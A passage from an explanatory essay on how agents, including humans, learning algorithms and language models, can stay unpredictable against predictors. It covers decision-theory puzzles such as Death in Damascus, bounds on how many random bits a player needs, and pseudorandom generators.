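| Can Death foresee the coin? | Can Death foresee the tie-break? | CDT agent who stays undecided | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | $500 | $499 |
| Yes | No | $500 | $0 |
| No | Yes | $0 | $499 |
| Yes | Yes | $0 | $0 |

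When Death can't foresee the tie-break, the man's indecision makes his choice as unpredictable as the coin would, for free. Schwarz counts these two cases against EDT, and they do count against it if an EDT agent has to choose outright between the cities and the coin. But an EDT agent that could leave the choice to the same free tie-break would see that this gives it an even chance of survival, and would prefer it to a coin that costs $1. The advantage in those rows comes from having free private bits, which agents of either kind could use.

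### The case that remains hard for CDT

The third row is the difficult one for CDT. Death can predict how the man's indecision will end but not how the coin will land, so the man can be unpredictable only by tossing the coin.

Schwarz argues that CDT doesn't recommend indecision here. If the man is undecided, he knows that he will die, so his present state is worth $0. But he doesn't know which city Death is in, so going straight to either one looks like an even chance of survival, worth $500. He should therefore move towards one of the cities, but as soon as he settles on it, the other looks better. He can't settle on the coin either. If he is sure that he will buy it, he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so going straight to Aleppo is worth $500 and the coin only $499. Therefore no choice or state of indecision is stable.

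In a later post, *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz considers what a causal theorist could say about this. Every option might be irrational, the theory might give no verdict, or it might be indeterminate what the man may do. Or the theory might need a backup rule for choosing among unstable options. Schwarz isn't sure which answer is right. His earlier post suggests ranking the options by how well the agent can expect to do once it has settled on each. This ranking puts the coin first, at $499, and each city at $0. EDT gives the same figures, so a causal theorist who adopts the ranking gets the man to buy the coin by using EDT's calculation.

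Schwarz also doubts that buying the coin is obviously right. Suppose the man must give up his arms to get it. If he is confident that he will make the trade, he should expect the same chance of survival from going straight to Aleppo and keeping his arms. A defender of EDT would answer that Death has already foreseen any such change of mind.

Lu questions whether the third row describes a possible situation. When deliberation ends in a tie, even the man can't tell which option he will choose, so Death's ability to foresee the choice needs explaining. Death might extrapolate from the man's past behaviour, but nothing in his past resembles a meeting with Death. Or Death might simulate the man's thinking, but a perfect simulation would end in the same tie. Lu adds that a man who can randomise for himself doesn't need a merchant, since he could toss the penny he would have paid with.

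This objection has some force when the agent is human, but much less when the agent is a computer program, as Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021). Anyone with the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly, including how it breaks ties (in alphabetical order, say). If someone then offers the program a toss of a physical coin that the predictor can't foresee, the program is in the third row without anything mysterious being involved.

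Lu's other argument is that people want to buy the coin because they confuse two situations. In one, a goalkeeper who saves 99 percent of penalties reads the kicker's muscles and face until the last moment. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the kick but leaves a small scar. The gadget is clearly worth using, even by CDT's standard, because it makes the goalkeeper's information useless. In the other, the goalkeeper predicts the kick when the kicker steps onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks that the gadget now only leaves a scar, and that Ahmed's problem is like this one. But if the goalkeeper still stops 99 percent of ordinary kicks with his eyes closed, kickers who use the gadget will score about half the time and other kickers once in a hundred. Lu accepts that causal theorists fare badly in such a case and blames the situation, much as two-boxers do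 in Newcomb's problem, but someone who doesn't already accept CDT has little reason to agree.

### A seller who profits from predictable buyers

Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer needs only a seller who is fairly good at prediction. A buyer may purchase one of two boxes for $1, or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer wouldn't take. Her predictions are right 75 percent of the time, and the buyer has no random bits she can't foresee.

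The box the buyer takes contains the $3 only if the seller's prediction was wrong. Buying therefore returns 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 on average, so EDT recommends declining. Oesterheld and Conitzer expect other one-boxing theories to agree.

CDT recommends buying. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2. Box 1 is full with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 is full with probability p₀ + p₁. These sum to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is ½ or more. Buying that box appears to earn an average profit of at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50. A CDT agent therefore buys it, but loses 25 cents on average.

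With a fair private coin, the buyer would earn at least 50 cents on average. If the seller expects the buyer to take box 1, only box 2 contains money, and the coin picks box 2 half the time. The odds are the same if she expects box 2, and if she expects no purchase, both boxes are full. An EDT agent would otherwise decline to buy a box, so it should pay up to 50 cents for the coin.

The coin doesn't protect every CDT agent, because tossing it never looks better to the agent than choosing the better of the two boxes. An agent that is indifferent between the boxes may toss the coin, but CDT also allows it to break the tie by a fixed rule that the seller can foresee.

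A seller who predicts only slightly better than chance can still exploit such an agent. If she is right 51 percent of the time, she can put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. The agent expects to gain at least a cent, but it finds the money only 49 percent of the time and loses about a cent on average.

Schwarz gives the causal theorist's reply in *More troublesome sequential choices*. An agent should judge its options by what it believes at the moment of choice. By that test it can't settle on either box or on declining, so it should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the agent makes a profit, while an EDT agent that declines gets nothing. But if she can foresee it, the agent again has no stable choice, as in the third row of the table.

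Oesterheld and Conitzer mention another possible fix, in which the buyer considers several sets of probabilities and judges each option by the set under which it does worst. Box 1 is probably empty under one set and box 2 under another, so the buyer declines both. This version of CDT avoids the loss and still recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

### When the seller punishes randomisers

Suppose that the seller now leaves both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will randomise, much as Nozick's predictor does. Oesterheld and Conitzer observe that nothing the buyer can do here is ratifiable, because whatever it settles on, something else then looks better. If the seller is right about randomisers 75 percent of the time too, the reasons are as follows:

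- **Taking box 1 for certain:** Box 2 is full with a probability of at least 75 percent, so it looks worth at least $1.25 after its price. The same argument applies to taking box 2.
- **Declining for certain:** Both boxes are full with a probability of at least 75 percent, so buying either one looks worth at least $1.25.
- **Any mix:** Every mix sometimes buys a box. Both boxes are empty with a probability of at least 75 percent, so a purchase is worth −$0.25 at best and declining looks better.

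The problem arises because the seller's rule is abrupt. A buyer that is certain to take box 1 finds box 2 full, while a buyer that takes box 1 99.9 percent of the time finds both boxes empty. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to the agent's probabilities. They also point out that a predictor responds continuously if it estimates those probabilities by sampling.

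Suppose, for example, that the seller runs the buyer's program twice with fresh random bits. If the two runs make the same choice, she fills each box that they didn't take, and if they differ she fills neither. Let the buyer take each box with probability q and decline the rest of the time. Each box is then full with probability

q² + (1 − 2q)².

At q = 0.237 this is one third, so each box is worth exactly the $1 it costs. This mix is ratifiable, but the buyer earns nothing on average. The buyer would do better at q = 0.103, earning 19 cents on average, but that mix isn't ratifiable, because each box is worth more than its price and the buyer would want to buy more often.

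### What learning agents do

An agent that learns by trial and error may end up with such a mix without considering decision theory. Bell and colleagues studied value-based learners, which estimate the average reward of each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In the environments they studied, rewards also depend on the learner's own probabilities of choosing each action. One example is a self-driving car whose caution other drivers learn to exploit.

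They proved that, under mild conditions, such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy. If another action did better under the current policy, the learner's estimates would eventually reflect this and the learner would change its policy.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing pays 10 with probability p, the probability that the learner one-boxes, and two-boxing always pays 5 more. The learner's average reward is

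10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest if it always one-boxes and earns 10. But two-boxing looks better at every p, so the only policy it can settle on is to always two-box and earn 5.

In Death in Damascus, going to each city with probability one half is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. Whether a learner finds this policy depends on how it uses its random bits. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimated value, except in a small and shrinking share of trials, when it chooses at random. It therefore never mixes evenly and never settles on a policy. Death can nearly always predict where it will be tomorrow, even if its visits to the two cities balance out in the long run.

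A softmax learner chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(estimate/temperature), so a higher temperature makes the choices more even. Bell and colleagues tested it on a variant of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0, so the best policy is to go to Aleppo with probability two thirds. The learner reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough. They also built a problem with three actions in which choosing each with equal probability is the only ratifiable policy, but softmax learners, in expectation, drift away from it.

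These results apply to simple learners that judge one action at a time. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that instead compares whole policies, including mixed ones, and picks the one with the highest average payoff in the worst case. In a Newcomb problem with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one, it one-boxes whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 55 percent, which is the best policy. They report that it also finds the best policy in Death in Damascus. But they gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in these problems, so it had nothing to learn. Its success shows the value of comparing whole policies, but leaves open how an agent could discover that a predictor is responding to its probabilities.

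### Working out the most a coin is worth

An agent can work out the highest price it should pay for a coin in six steps:

1. **Find out what the predictor foresees.** This includes the agent's outright choices, its tie-breaks and the coin itself. A coin that the predictor can foresee is worth nothing under any of the theories.
2. **Look for free private bits.** An agent that already has enough of them shouldn't pay for more.
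3. **Check the timing.** If the agent can buy the coin before the predictor makes its forecast, the purchase can change the forecast. CDT then values the coin as EDT does, so an agent that is unsure which theory is right should get its bits early.
4. **For EDT,** work out the average payoff given each free choice and take the highest. Subtract this from the average payoff given that the agent uses the coin, leaving out the price.
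5. **For FDT,** do the same, but let the forecast vary only where the predictor is modelling the agent's decision procedure. If the forecast rests on something that the procedure doesn't affect, such as the agent's university subject, hold it fixed.
6. **For CDT,** hold the forecast fixed if the predictor has already made it. The coin is then worth no more than the best free choice, so the limit is zero. Check too whether any choice is stable.

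The table gives the resulting limits for a fair coin. Except in the second row, the agent has no private bits of its own.

| Situation | EDT | FDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death foresees everything but the coin | $500 | $500 | $0, no stable choice |
| The same, but the man has a free private coin | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The same, but the man can buy before Death predicts | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Death foresees every tie-break but only 60 percent of outright choices | $100 | $100 | $0, no stable choice |
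| Adversarial Offer | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0, no stable choice |
| Adversarial Offer with empty boxes for randomisers | $0 | $0 | $0, no stable choice |

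## Getting enough random bits for repeated play

The man in Damascus needs only one coin toss, but a player who meets the same opponent repeatedly needs new bits each time. In n rounds of matching pennies, a fair toss for every round takes n bits. Budinich and Fortnow proved that if the opponent knows the player's program and has unlimited computing power, then for any g between 0 and 1, the opponent can beat a player with fewer than n(1 − g) random bits by an average of at least g per round. At stakes of $1, a player with just under 9,000 bits for 10,000 rounds can lose at least 10 cents a round on average to such an opponent, or $1,000 in all.

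### How an opponent exploits missing bits

The player's moves depend only on its program, its random bits and the opponent's past moves. The opponent knows everything except the bits, and k bits can come up in only 2ᵏ ways. It therefore proceeds as follows:

1. List the 2ᵏ candidates, one for each way the bits could have come up.
2. Work out what each candidate would play in the coming round, and bet on the move that most of them would make.
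3. After the round, strike out every candidate that would have made a different move from the one the player made.
4. Repeat with the candidates that remain.

Suppose the player has two random bits for four rounds. It might use one bit to choose heads or tails in each of the first two rounds and then play heads twice, so the candidate sequences are HHHH, HTHH, THHH and TTHH. In each of the first two rounds, half the candidates have heads and half have tails, so the opponent breaks even on average. All four have heads in the last two rounds, so the opponent wins $1 in each. Over the four rounds, the opponent wins an average of 50 cents per round.

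Spreading the bits out doesn't help. If the player tosses a coin in rounds 1 and 3 and repeats its previous move in rounds 2 and 4, the opponent breaks even on the coin tosses and wins the other two rounds, which again averages 50 cents a round. Other programs do worse. If the two bits choose among HHHH, THHH, HTHH and HHTH, an opponent that follows the majority can bet on heads throughout. It gains $4 against the first candidate and $2 against each of the others, an average of 62.5 cents a round.

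The method works because each loss lets the opponent rule out at least half of the remaining candidates, since at most half of them would have made the player's move. A list of 2ᵏ candidates can halve only k times before one is left, and from then on the opponent wins every round. Against a player with 100 random bits, the opponent can lose at most 100 rounds, however long the game lasts.

To get the exact bound, Budinich and Fortnow also count what the opponent learns when it wins. If a fraction p of the candidates would make the majority move, the opponent gains 2p − 1 dollars on average in that round. It also learns, on average,

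H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information about the player's random bits. At p = ½ the opponent gains nothing but learns one full bit, and at p = 1 it gains $1 and learns nothing. At p = ¾ it gains 50 cents and learns 0.81 bits. The two numbers always add up to at least 1, so over n rounds they total at least n. Since the opponent can't learn more than k bits, it must gain at least n − k dollars.

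Against this opponent, one random bit thus protects the player for at most one round, however clever the player's program is. The player can achieve this by tossing a coin for k rounds and playing anything in the rest, where it loses at most $1 a round. But a list for just 128 bits would have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ entries, far too many for any real computer, so a short seed may still be enough against opponents with limited computing power.

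### Games that need only a few bits

Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2018), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, extend the result to every two-player zero-sum game with no pure-strategy equilibrium. They measure randomness by entropy, the average amount of information in a draw, which for two actions is the H(p) above. In equilibrium, each player needs an amount of randomness proportional to the number of rounds. If a player falls short by a fixed fraction, the opponent can gain at least a fixed amount per round.

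The guard who protects site 1 with probability ¾, for example, needs at least 0.81 bits per attack, or about 8,100 bits for 10,000 attacks. The guard can produce this mix by tossing a coin up to twice, protecting site 2 if both tosses land tails and site 1 otherwise. The second toss is needed only when the first lands tails, so this takes 1.5 tosses per attack on average.

Low entropy guarantees a loss, but a player can still lose with high entropy. A coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time has an entropy of 0.97 bits, so in matching pennies the bound guarantees the opponent only about 3 cents a round. But an opponent that always bets on heads gains 20 cents a round, as the first section showed.

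When both players can gain by cooperating, a few bits can last for any number of rounds. In an example from Hubáček and colleagues, each player can cooperate, play heads, play tails or punish:

- If both cooperate, each gets 3.
- A player who plays heads or tails against a cooperator gets 6, and the cooperator gets −3.
- If neither cooperates nor punishes, they play matching pennies for a stake of 1.
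- If one player punishes, both get −3, and if both punish, both get −4.

In a single round, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose between heads and tails by tossing a coin, which gives an average payoff of 0. In a longer game, they can cooperate until the last round and toss a coin then. If either player cheats before the last round, the other punishes in every remaining round. A player who cheats gains 3 once but loses at least 3 afterwards, so neither has a reason to cheat. Each player needs one random bit, whether the game lasts 10 rounds or 10,000.

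Zero-sum games don't allow this, because threats about later rounds can't deter a player from exploiting a predictable move. The player can take the gain and then play its maximin mix for the rest of the game, which guarantees as much as it would have averaged anyway. The players therefore have to be unpredictable in every round.

The saving in the cooperative example depends on a threat that neither player would want to carry out, because punishing also leaves the punisher with −3 or less. Hubáček and colleagues say that players can save bits using only credible threats if the one-round game has two equilibria with different payoffs for each player, but this game has only one equilibrium. If nobody believes the threat, cooperation fails in the last round and then in each earlier round, so the players again need a coin toss in every round.

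### How well people randomise

People without a coin often try to be unpredictable by thinking of a random move. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, tested how well this works. They paid 52 students according to their results in 300 rounds against a computer. The computer had several simple predictors, each tracking what the student tended to play after a particular run of recent moves, and in each round it used whichever had done best lately. It beat more than 95 percent of the students. Against one, it won 198 rounds and lost 47.

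The students' overall frequencies revealed little of this weakness. On average they chose rock 107 times, paper 96 times and scissors 97 times. An opponent that knew only these averages would always play paper and win about 10 more rounds than it lost.

In *Characterizing human random-sequence generation* (Wong, Merholz and Maoz, 2021), students played 200 rounds against a computer that looked for patterns in their moves and results. The researchers told 48 of the students how the computer worked and that they had to be as random as possible to win. Only 4 of them beat it, compared with 3 of the 51 who weren't told, so the advice made no clear difference. The students started with 100 points, and both groups finished with fewer than 80 on average.

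Wong and colleagues also measured how much a standard compression program could shorten each student's sequence of moves. By this measure, the sequences from the game looked as random as those from Python's pseudorandom generator. But the comparison was lenient, because it required only that a group's average fall within the normal range for single random sequences. The computer still found enough of a pattern to win. One known human weakness is switching too often, which produces too few long runs of the same move.

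Competition helps somewhat. The students' sequences were more random during the game than before or after it. *Challenging local realism with human choices* (2018), a physics project that used bits supplied by the public, exploited this effect by having people play matching pennies against a predictor that based its guesses on up to three previous moves.

### How well language models randomise

Language models choose each word by a random draw, so they might do better. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They compared the base model, trained only to continue text, with four aligned versions, trained further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer.

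Each model played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors. The opponent saw the model's probabilities for its next move, but not the move itself, and played whatever beat the most likely move. A model that chose each move with equal probability would have broken even. West and Potts also tested hide-and-seek, in which the opponent searched the place where the model was most likely to hide. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

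| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model, 8 billion | −21.6 | 33.8 |
| Aligned versions, 8 billion | −40.1 to −25.4 | −55.2 to −13.0 |
| Base model, 70 billion | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Aligned versions, 70 billion | −50.1 to −21.3 | −38.0 to 6.2 |

Every aligned version did worse than its base model in both games, though the base models also fell well short of the ideal. The aligned versions became more predictable after a win or a draw than after a loss.

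They also avoided repeating numbers. When asked for ten random whole numbers from 0 to 10, they most often gave ten different ones. A truly random sequence has no repeats only about once in 650 attempts, and most often has three.

More recent work suggests that several stages of training contribute to the problem. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) measured how much probability would have to move for the choices of the open model OLMo 2 to match the requested mix. The share was 24 percent for the base model and rose at each of three later training stages, to 44 percent. When they asked GPT-4o for a coin flip, it answered "heads" 85 percent of the time, so an opponent betting on heads would gain 70 cents a round. The model could describe a 70/30 mix accurately, but when asked to sample from one, it gave the more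 likely answer every time.

Newer models still have this problem. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) drew 100 samples from each model on each of 448 tasks and checked whether they were consistent with the correct distribution. No model passed more than 40 percent of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed about 15 percent, fewer than a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) asked 11 models for 1,000 samples from each of 15 distributions in separate requests, and 10 of the models failed on every distribution.

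Showing a model its earlier choices can even out how often it picks each option without making it less predictable. Foster asked six models to make ten 50/50 choices in a row with their previous choices in view. Five of them chose the named option 49 to 55 percent of the time, but they did so by switching options 80 to 99 percent of the time. An opponent who bet on a switch would gain 60 to 98 cents a round after the first. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each option, whereas only about 12 of 48 would with fair coin tosses.

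With the random-number tool, the models' frequencies differed from the stated probabilities by at most 3 percentage points on average, compared with 15 to 19 points without it. But in Foster's version of matching pennies, some models often didn't use the tool. Gemma 4 drew a number in 98 percent of its decisions when the prizes for matching were equal, but in only 7 percent when one was larger. Opponents could still earn about 4 to 14 percent more than their equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. Foster found no clear gain for opponents against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, which used the tool in most decisions.

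Foster therefore recommends giving the model both the probabilities and the tool if the right mix is known. A stricter arrangement would have an ordinary program make the draw and carry out the result, so that the model cannot ignore it.

### Testing a source by betting against it

Frequency tests count how often each move, pair of moves or longer block appears. *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies* (Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia, 2015) shows how such tests miss obvious patterns. A player that alternates heads and tails passes a test of single moves but fails a test of pairs. A player that cycles through the four possible pairs passes the test of pairs but fails on longer blocks. Writing out the whole numbers in binary one after another (0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) gives a sequence that, if long enough, passes the test for blocks of any length, yet anyone who recognises the rule can predict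 every digit.

A pattern may also affect only some rounds. Pavlovic and colleagues describe a player who tosses a coin in the even rounds and alternates heads and tails in the odd ones. An opponent who notices the pattern will win every odd round, for an overall average of 50 cents a round. Under Budinich and Fortnow's bound, a player with one random bit for every two rounds must lose this much.

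Pavlovic and colleagues propose to define a sequence of moves as random if no opponent of a given computing power can find a rule that predicts it. The opponent looks for a rule that describes the past moves in fewer bits than the moves themselves take up. For any one rule, fewer than one in 512 sequences of a given length can be shortened by 10 bits or more, so a rule that does this probably reflects a real pattern. But an opponent that tries thousands of rules will find some that fit by luck, so it should check a rule on new moves before relying on it.

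An agent can test its own source in the same way, by having predictors bet on its output before it plays for real. Against a fair coin, a predictor's winnings over 10,000 rounds average $0, with a standard deviation of $100. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, a predictor that always bets on heads would win about $2,000, far more than luck would explain. If it lands heads 51% of the time, the same predictor would win about $200. Luck alone would produce at least that much in about one test in 40, so detecting such a small bias reliably takes more rounds.

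Passing these tests doesn't prove that a source is safe, since a better predictor might still find a pattern. The tests also don't measure privacy. A published table of random digits could pass all of them, but an opponent with the same table would win every round.

### Correcting a biased coin

An agent can get fair bits from a biased coin without knowing the bias. The entry *unbiased coin flipping algorithm*, in a dictionary from NIST, the US standards agency, gives a method it traces to von Neumann's *Various Techniques Used in Connection With Random Digits* (1951). The agent tosses the coin twice and records a 1 for heads then tails or a 0 for tails then heads. If the two tosses match, it discards them and starts again. If the coin lands heads with probability p, each of the two recorded sequences has probability p(1 − p), so 1 and 0 are equally likely.

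With a 60/40 coin, this correction can use only 48 percent of pairs, so each fair bit takes about 4.2 tosses on average. With a 90/10 coin, it takes about 11. The web guide *make a fair coin from a biased coin* mentions later methods by Elias and Peres that waste fewer tosses.

The guide also warns that the result may not be fair if the bias changes between tosses or if successive tosses are correlated. Suppose the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time on the first toss of each pair and 50 percent on the second. The probability of heads then tails is 0.3, and the probability of tails then heads is 0.2, so 60 percent of the output bits are 1s. Correlation can bias the output even more. A source that alternates between heads and tails, as some of Foster's models nearly did, produces the same pair every time, so every output bit is the same.

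If the tosses are independent but the bias drifts, the agent can instead make a fixed number of tosses and check whether the number of heads is even or odd. With five tosses, none more lopsided than 60/40, an opponent could gain at most about $3 over 10,000 rounds of matching pennies. Like von Neumann's method, this works only if the tosses are private, because an opponent who sees them can compute the corrected bit too.

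## Judging whether pseudorandom bits protect against a stronger predictor

An agent with only 128 fair bits can play a 10,000-round match by using them as the seed of a pseudorandom generator. But the generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ sequences that coin tosses could, so the agent is safe only if the predictor can't work out which sequence the agent is using or exploit the limited set of sequences in another way.

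Assume that the predictor has the generator's program and sees every past move, but doesn't know the seed. (A predictor that can read the seed can run the generator itself and win every round.)

### What a generator has to achieve

Cryptographers limit the amount of computation the predictor can do. Budinich and Fortnow model the predictor as a family of circuits, one for each input length n, and measure its computation by the number of logic gates. A predictor is efficient if this number stays below nᵏ for some fixed k. Gate counts of n² and n¹⁰⁰ both qualify, but 2ⁿ doesn't, because it eventually outgrows every fixed power of n.

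A one-way function f is easy to compute and hard to invert. More exactly, a program can compute f(x) in polynomial time, but an efficient circuit given only f(x), for a random n-bit x, has less than a 1/nᶜ chance of finding an input with that output. This must hold for every c, once n is large enough. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher that scrambles 128-bit blocks with a secret key, provides a rough example. If x is the key and f(x) is the result of scrambling a block of zeros, a laptop can compute f(x) almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way to recover the key from f(x).

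Two sources of n-bit strings are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient test can tell them apart. A test C reads a string and outputs 0 or 1. If X and Y are strings from the two sources, the condition is that

|Pr(C(X) = 1) − Pr(C(Y) = 1)| < 1/nᶜ

for every efficient C, every c and all large enough n. A cryptographic pseudorandom generator is a polynomial-time program whose output, given a random seed, is indistinguishable from fair coin tosses.

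In matching pennies, the agent cares most about next-bit unpredictability. A generator has this property if no efficient predictor that has seen the first i − 1 bits can guess bit i with probability above ½ + 1/nᶜ, for every c and all large enough n. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that a generator's output is unpredictable in this sense if and only if efficient tests can't distinguish it from coin tosses.

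One direction of Yao's theorem is easy to prove. Anyone who can predict the generator's 500th bit from the first 499 better than chance can use that prediction to distinguish the generator from coin tosses. The test outputs 1 if the prediction is right, which happens half the time for coin tosses and more often for the generator.

Conversely, a test that distinguishes the generator's strings from random ones can be used to predict a bit. Suppose the test outputs 1 for 50 percent of random strings and 51 percent of the generator's strings. Consider strings whose first i bits come from the generator and whose remaining bits come from coin tosses. As i rises from 0 to n, the proportion of strings for which the test outputs 1 rises from 50 to 51 percent, so at least one of the n steps must add 0.01/n or more. A predictor can use that step to guess bit i. It picks a value for the bit at random,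 fills in the rest of the string with coin tosses and runs the test, then keeps its guess if the test outputs 1 and reverses it otherwise. It is right with probability at least ½ + 0.01/n. For 10,000 bits, that guarantees an advantage of only one in a million over chance, but the definition rules out even an advantage this small if it shrinks no faster than an inverse power of n.

Budinich and Fortnow describe a generator built from a one-way permutation f, which is a one-way function that never gives two inputs the same output. The seed consists of two random strings, x and y. The generator applies f n times, starting with x and using each result as the next input. From each result it takes the bits at the positions where y has a 1, and records a 1 if an odd number of them are 1s and a 0 otherwise. It then outputs the recorded bits in reverse order. Even a predictor that knew y and the last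 result would have to invert f to find the result before it. In 1999 Johan Håstad and three colleagues showed how to build a generator from any one-way function.

### How a winning opponent becomes a test

Suppose a player takes its moves from a generator, and an efficient opponent wins an average of g dollars a round at matching pennies. Budinich and Fortnow turn that opponent into a test that breaks the generator:

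1. Find a round in which the opponent wins at least g on average. There must be one, since g is its average over all the rounds.
2. Take the n-bit string to be tested and treat it as the player's moves.
3. Run the opponent's program against these moves, showing it each one only after it has made its own.
4. Output 1 if the opponent wins the chosen round, and 0 otherwise.

The opponent wins the chosen round half the time if the string comes from coin tosses, whatever program it uses, and with probability at least (1 + g)/2 if the string comes from the generator. For example, an opponent that gains 2 cents a round gives a test that outputs 1 for 50 percent of random strings and at least 51 percent of the generator's strings.

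The test takes little more computation than the opponent's program, so it is efficient if the opponent is. Efficient opponents must therefore earn almost nothing against a cryptographic generator. If no test using a given amount of computation can distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses by more than one part in a million, then an opponent using roughly that much computation gains at most $0.000002 a round, or 2 cents over 10,000 rounds.

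The same reasoning applies to other games, such as the one in which a guard protects one of two sites and loses up to 3 per attack. A test can run the guard's and attacker's programs together, using the string as the guard's random bits, and output 1 with probability equal to one third of the guard's loss in a chosen round. If the attacker does more damage in that round when the bits come from the generator than when they come from a coin, the test detects the difference. This also works for a guard who learns from past attacks, because the test can simulate the learning.

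### Whether the agent has to outspend the predictor

There are two kinds of pseudorandom generator, and their definitions differ mainly in the order of two phrases:

- For a cryptographic generator, **there is** one generator that works against observers of size nᵏ **for every** k.
- For a complexity-theoretic generator, **for every** k **there is** a generator that works against observers of size nᵏ.

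With a cryptographic generator, the agent can choose the generator first and still be protected against a predictor that runs for any polynomial number of steps. The agent might run its generator in n³ steps and remain safe from a predictor that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps. With a complexity-theoretic generator, the agent has to know the limit on the predictor's computation before it chooses, and then do more computation than the predictor can.

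Pseudorandom bits that protect against one predictor can fail against a stronger one because the seed is too short. A complexity-theoretic generator needs only C log₂ n random bits, where C is a constant, to protect n output bits against circuits of size n. It needs Ck log₂ n bits and about nᶜᵏ steps to protect them against circuits of size nᵏ. For 10,000 rounds, a seed of 4 log₂ n bits has about 53 bits, so there are about 10¹⁶ possible seeds. A predictor limited to 10⁸ steps can't try them all, but one with 10²⁵ steps can run the generator on every seed and see which output matches the moves so far.

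A cryptographic generator might instead use √n random bits for n rounds. For 10,000 rounds that is 100 bits, or about 10³⁰ possible seeds. For a million rounds it is 1,000 bits, or about 10³⁰¹ seeds, while n⁴ is only 10²⁴. The number of seeds grows faster than any polynomial in n, so when n is large, a polynomial-time predictor cannot try them all.

Complexity-theoretic generators suit their original purpose of removing coin tosses from algorithms. An algorithm that sorts a list has a known running time and won't run longer to detect patterns in its own random bits, but an opponent with money at stake may well use the extra computation to do so.

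Both definitions apply only once n is "large enough", and how large may depend on the predictor. They therefore can't be used to show that a particular generator with a 128-bit seed is secure. To judge such a generator, the agent has to rely on estimates of how much computation the best known attack would need.

### What bounded players can do with short seeds

Budinich and Fortnow's theorem 4.1 covers n rounds of matching pennies between two players who can run only polynomial-time programs. The theorem is about approximate equilibria in which each player uses at most nᵟ random bits and neither could gain more than 1/nᵏ a round by changing its strategy. Such equilibria exist for every positive δ and k, once n is large enough, if and only if one-way functions exist. With δ = ½, a match 100 times as long needs only 10 times as many random bits.

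If one-way functions exist, both players can use cryptographic generators, and a player who found a better reply would have found a test that distinguishes the generator's output from random bits. If one-way functions don't exist, neither do cryptographic generators, so by Yao's theorem each player can predict the other's moves with an accuracy noticeably above one half. Since the game is zero-sum, at least one player isn't winning and would do better to switch to predicting.

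Theorem 5.1 gives the players different resources. The first can use circuits of size up to nᵏ and nᵟ random bits. The second has only M log n random bits but can run for any polynomial time. They still reach an approximate equilibrium, with any positive tolerance, if three conditions hold:

- One-way functions exist.
- Some problem is solvable in time exponential in its input length, but not by circuits much smaller than that.
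- M is large enough for the second player's generator to cover circuits of size nᵏ, and k is large enough for the first player to run a cryptographic generator.

The first player has less computing time than the second but is safe because its generator is cryptographic. The second player can rely on a complexity-theoretic generator because it has more computing time than the first. Extra computing time can thus make up for a shortage of random bits, but only against an opponent with less computing time than the agent.

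Hubáček and colleagues prove a converse for all two-player zero-sum games in which no pure strategy is always at least as good as the rest. If one-way functions don't exist and a player's supply of random bits grows more slowly than the number of rounds, an efficient opponent can beat the value of the game. The opponent begins by playing its own maximin mix, which guarantees it at least the value of the game on average. Meanwhile, it uses a learning algorithm by Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum to work out the player's random bits from the player's moves. This takes a number of rounds proportional to the number of bits. Once the opponent can forecast the player's next move, it plays the best reply.

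The gain Hubáček and colleagues prove is small, because their argument counts only the one round in which the opponent uses its forecast. At stakes of $1, that is less than $1 over the whole match, or under a hundredth of a cent per round in a match of 10,000 rounds. They leave open whether an efficient opponent could win a fixed amount per round, as an opponent with unlimited computing power can.

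The table shows how the two kinds of generator fare against different predictors, assuming that both kinds exist.

| Predictor | Complexity-theoretic generator | Cryptographic generator |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker than the agent | Protects, if the predictor's budget is below the generator's bound | Protects |
| Polynomially stronger than the agent | Fails once the predictor can try all the seeds | Protects |
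| Able to search all the seeds in use | Fails | Fails until the agent uses a longer seed |
| Unbounded | Fails | Fails, so the agent needs a true random bit for every round |

### How long a seed search takes

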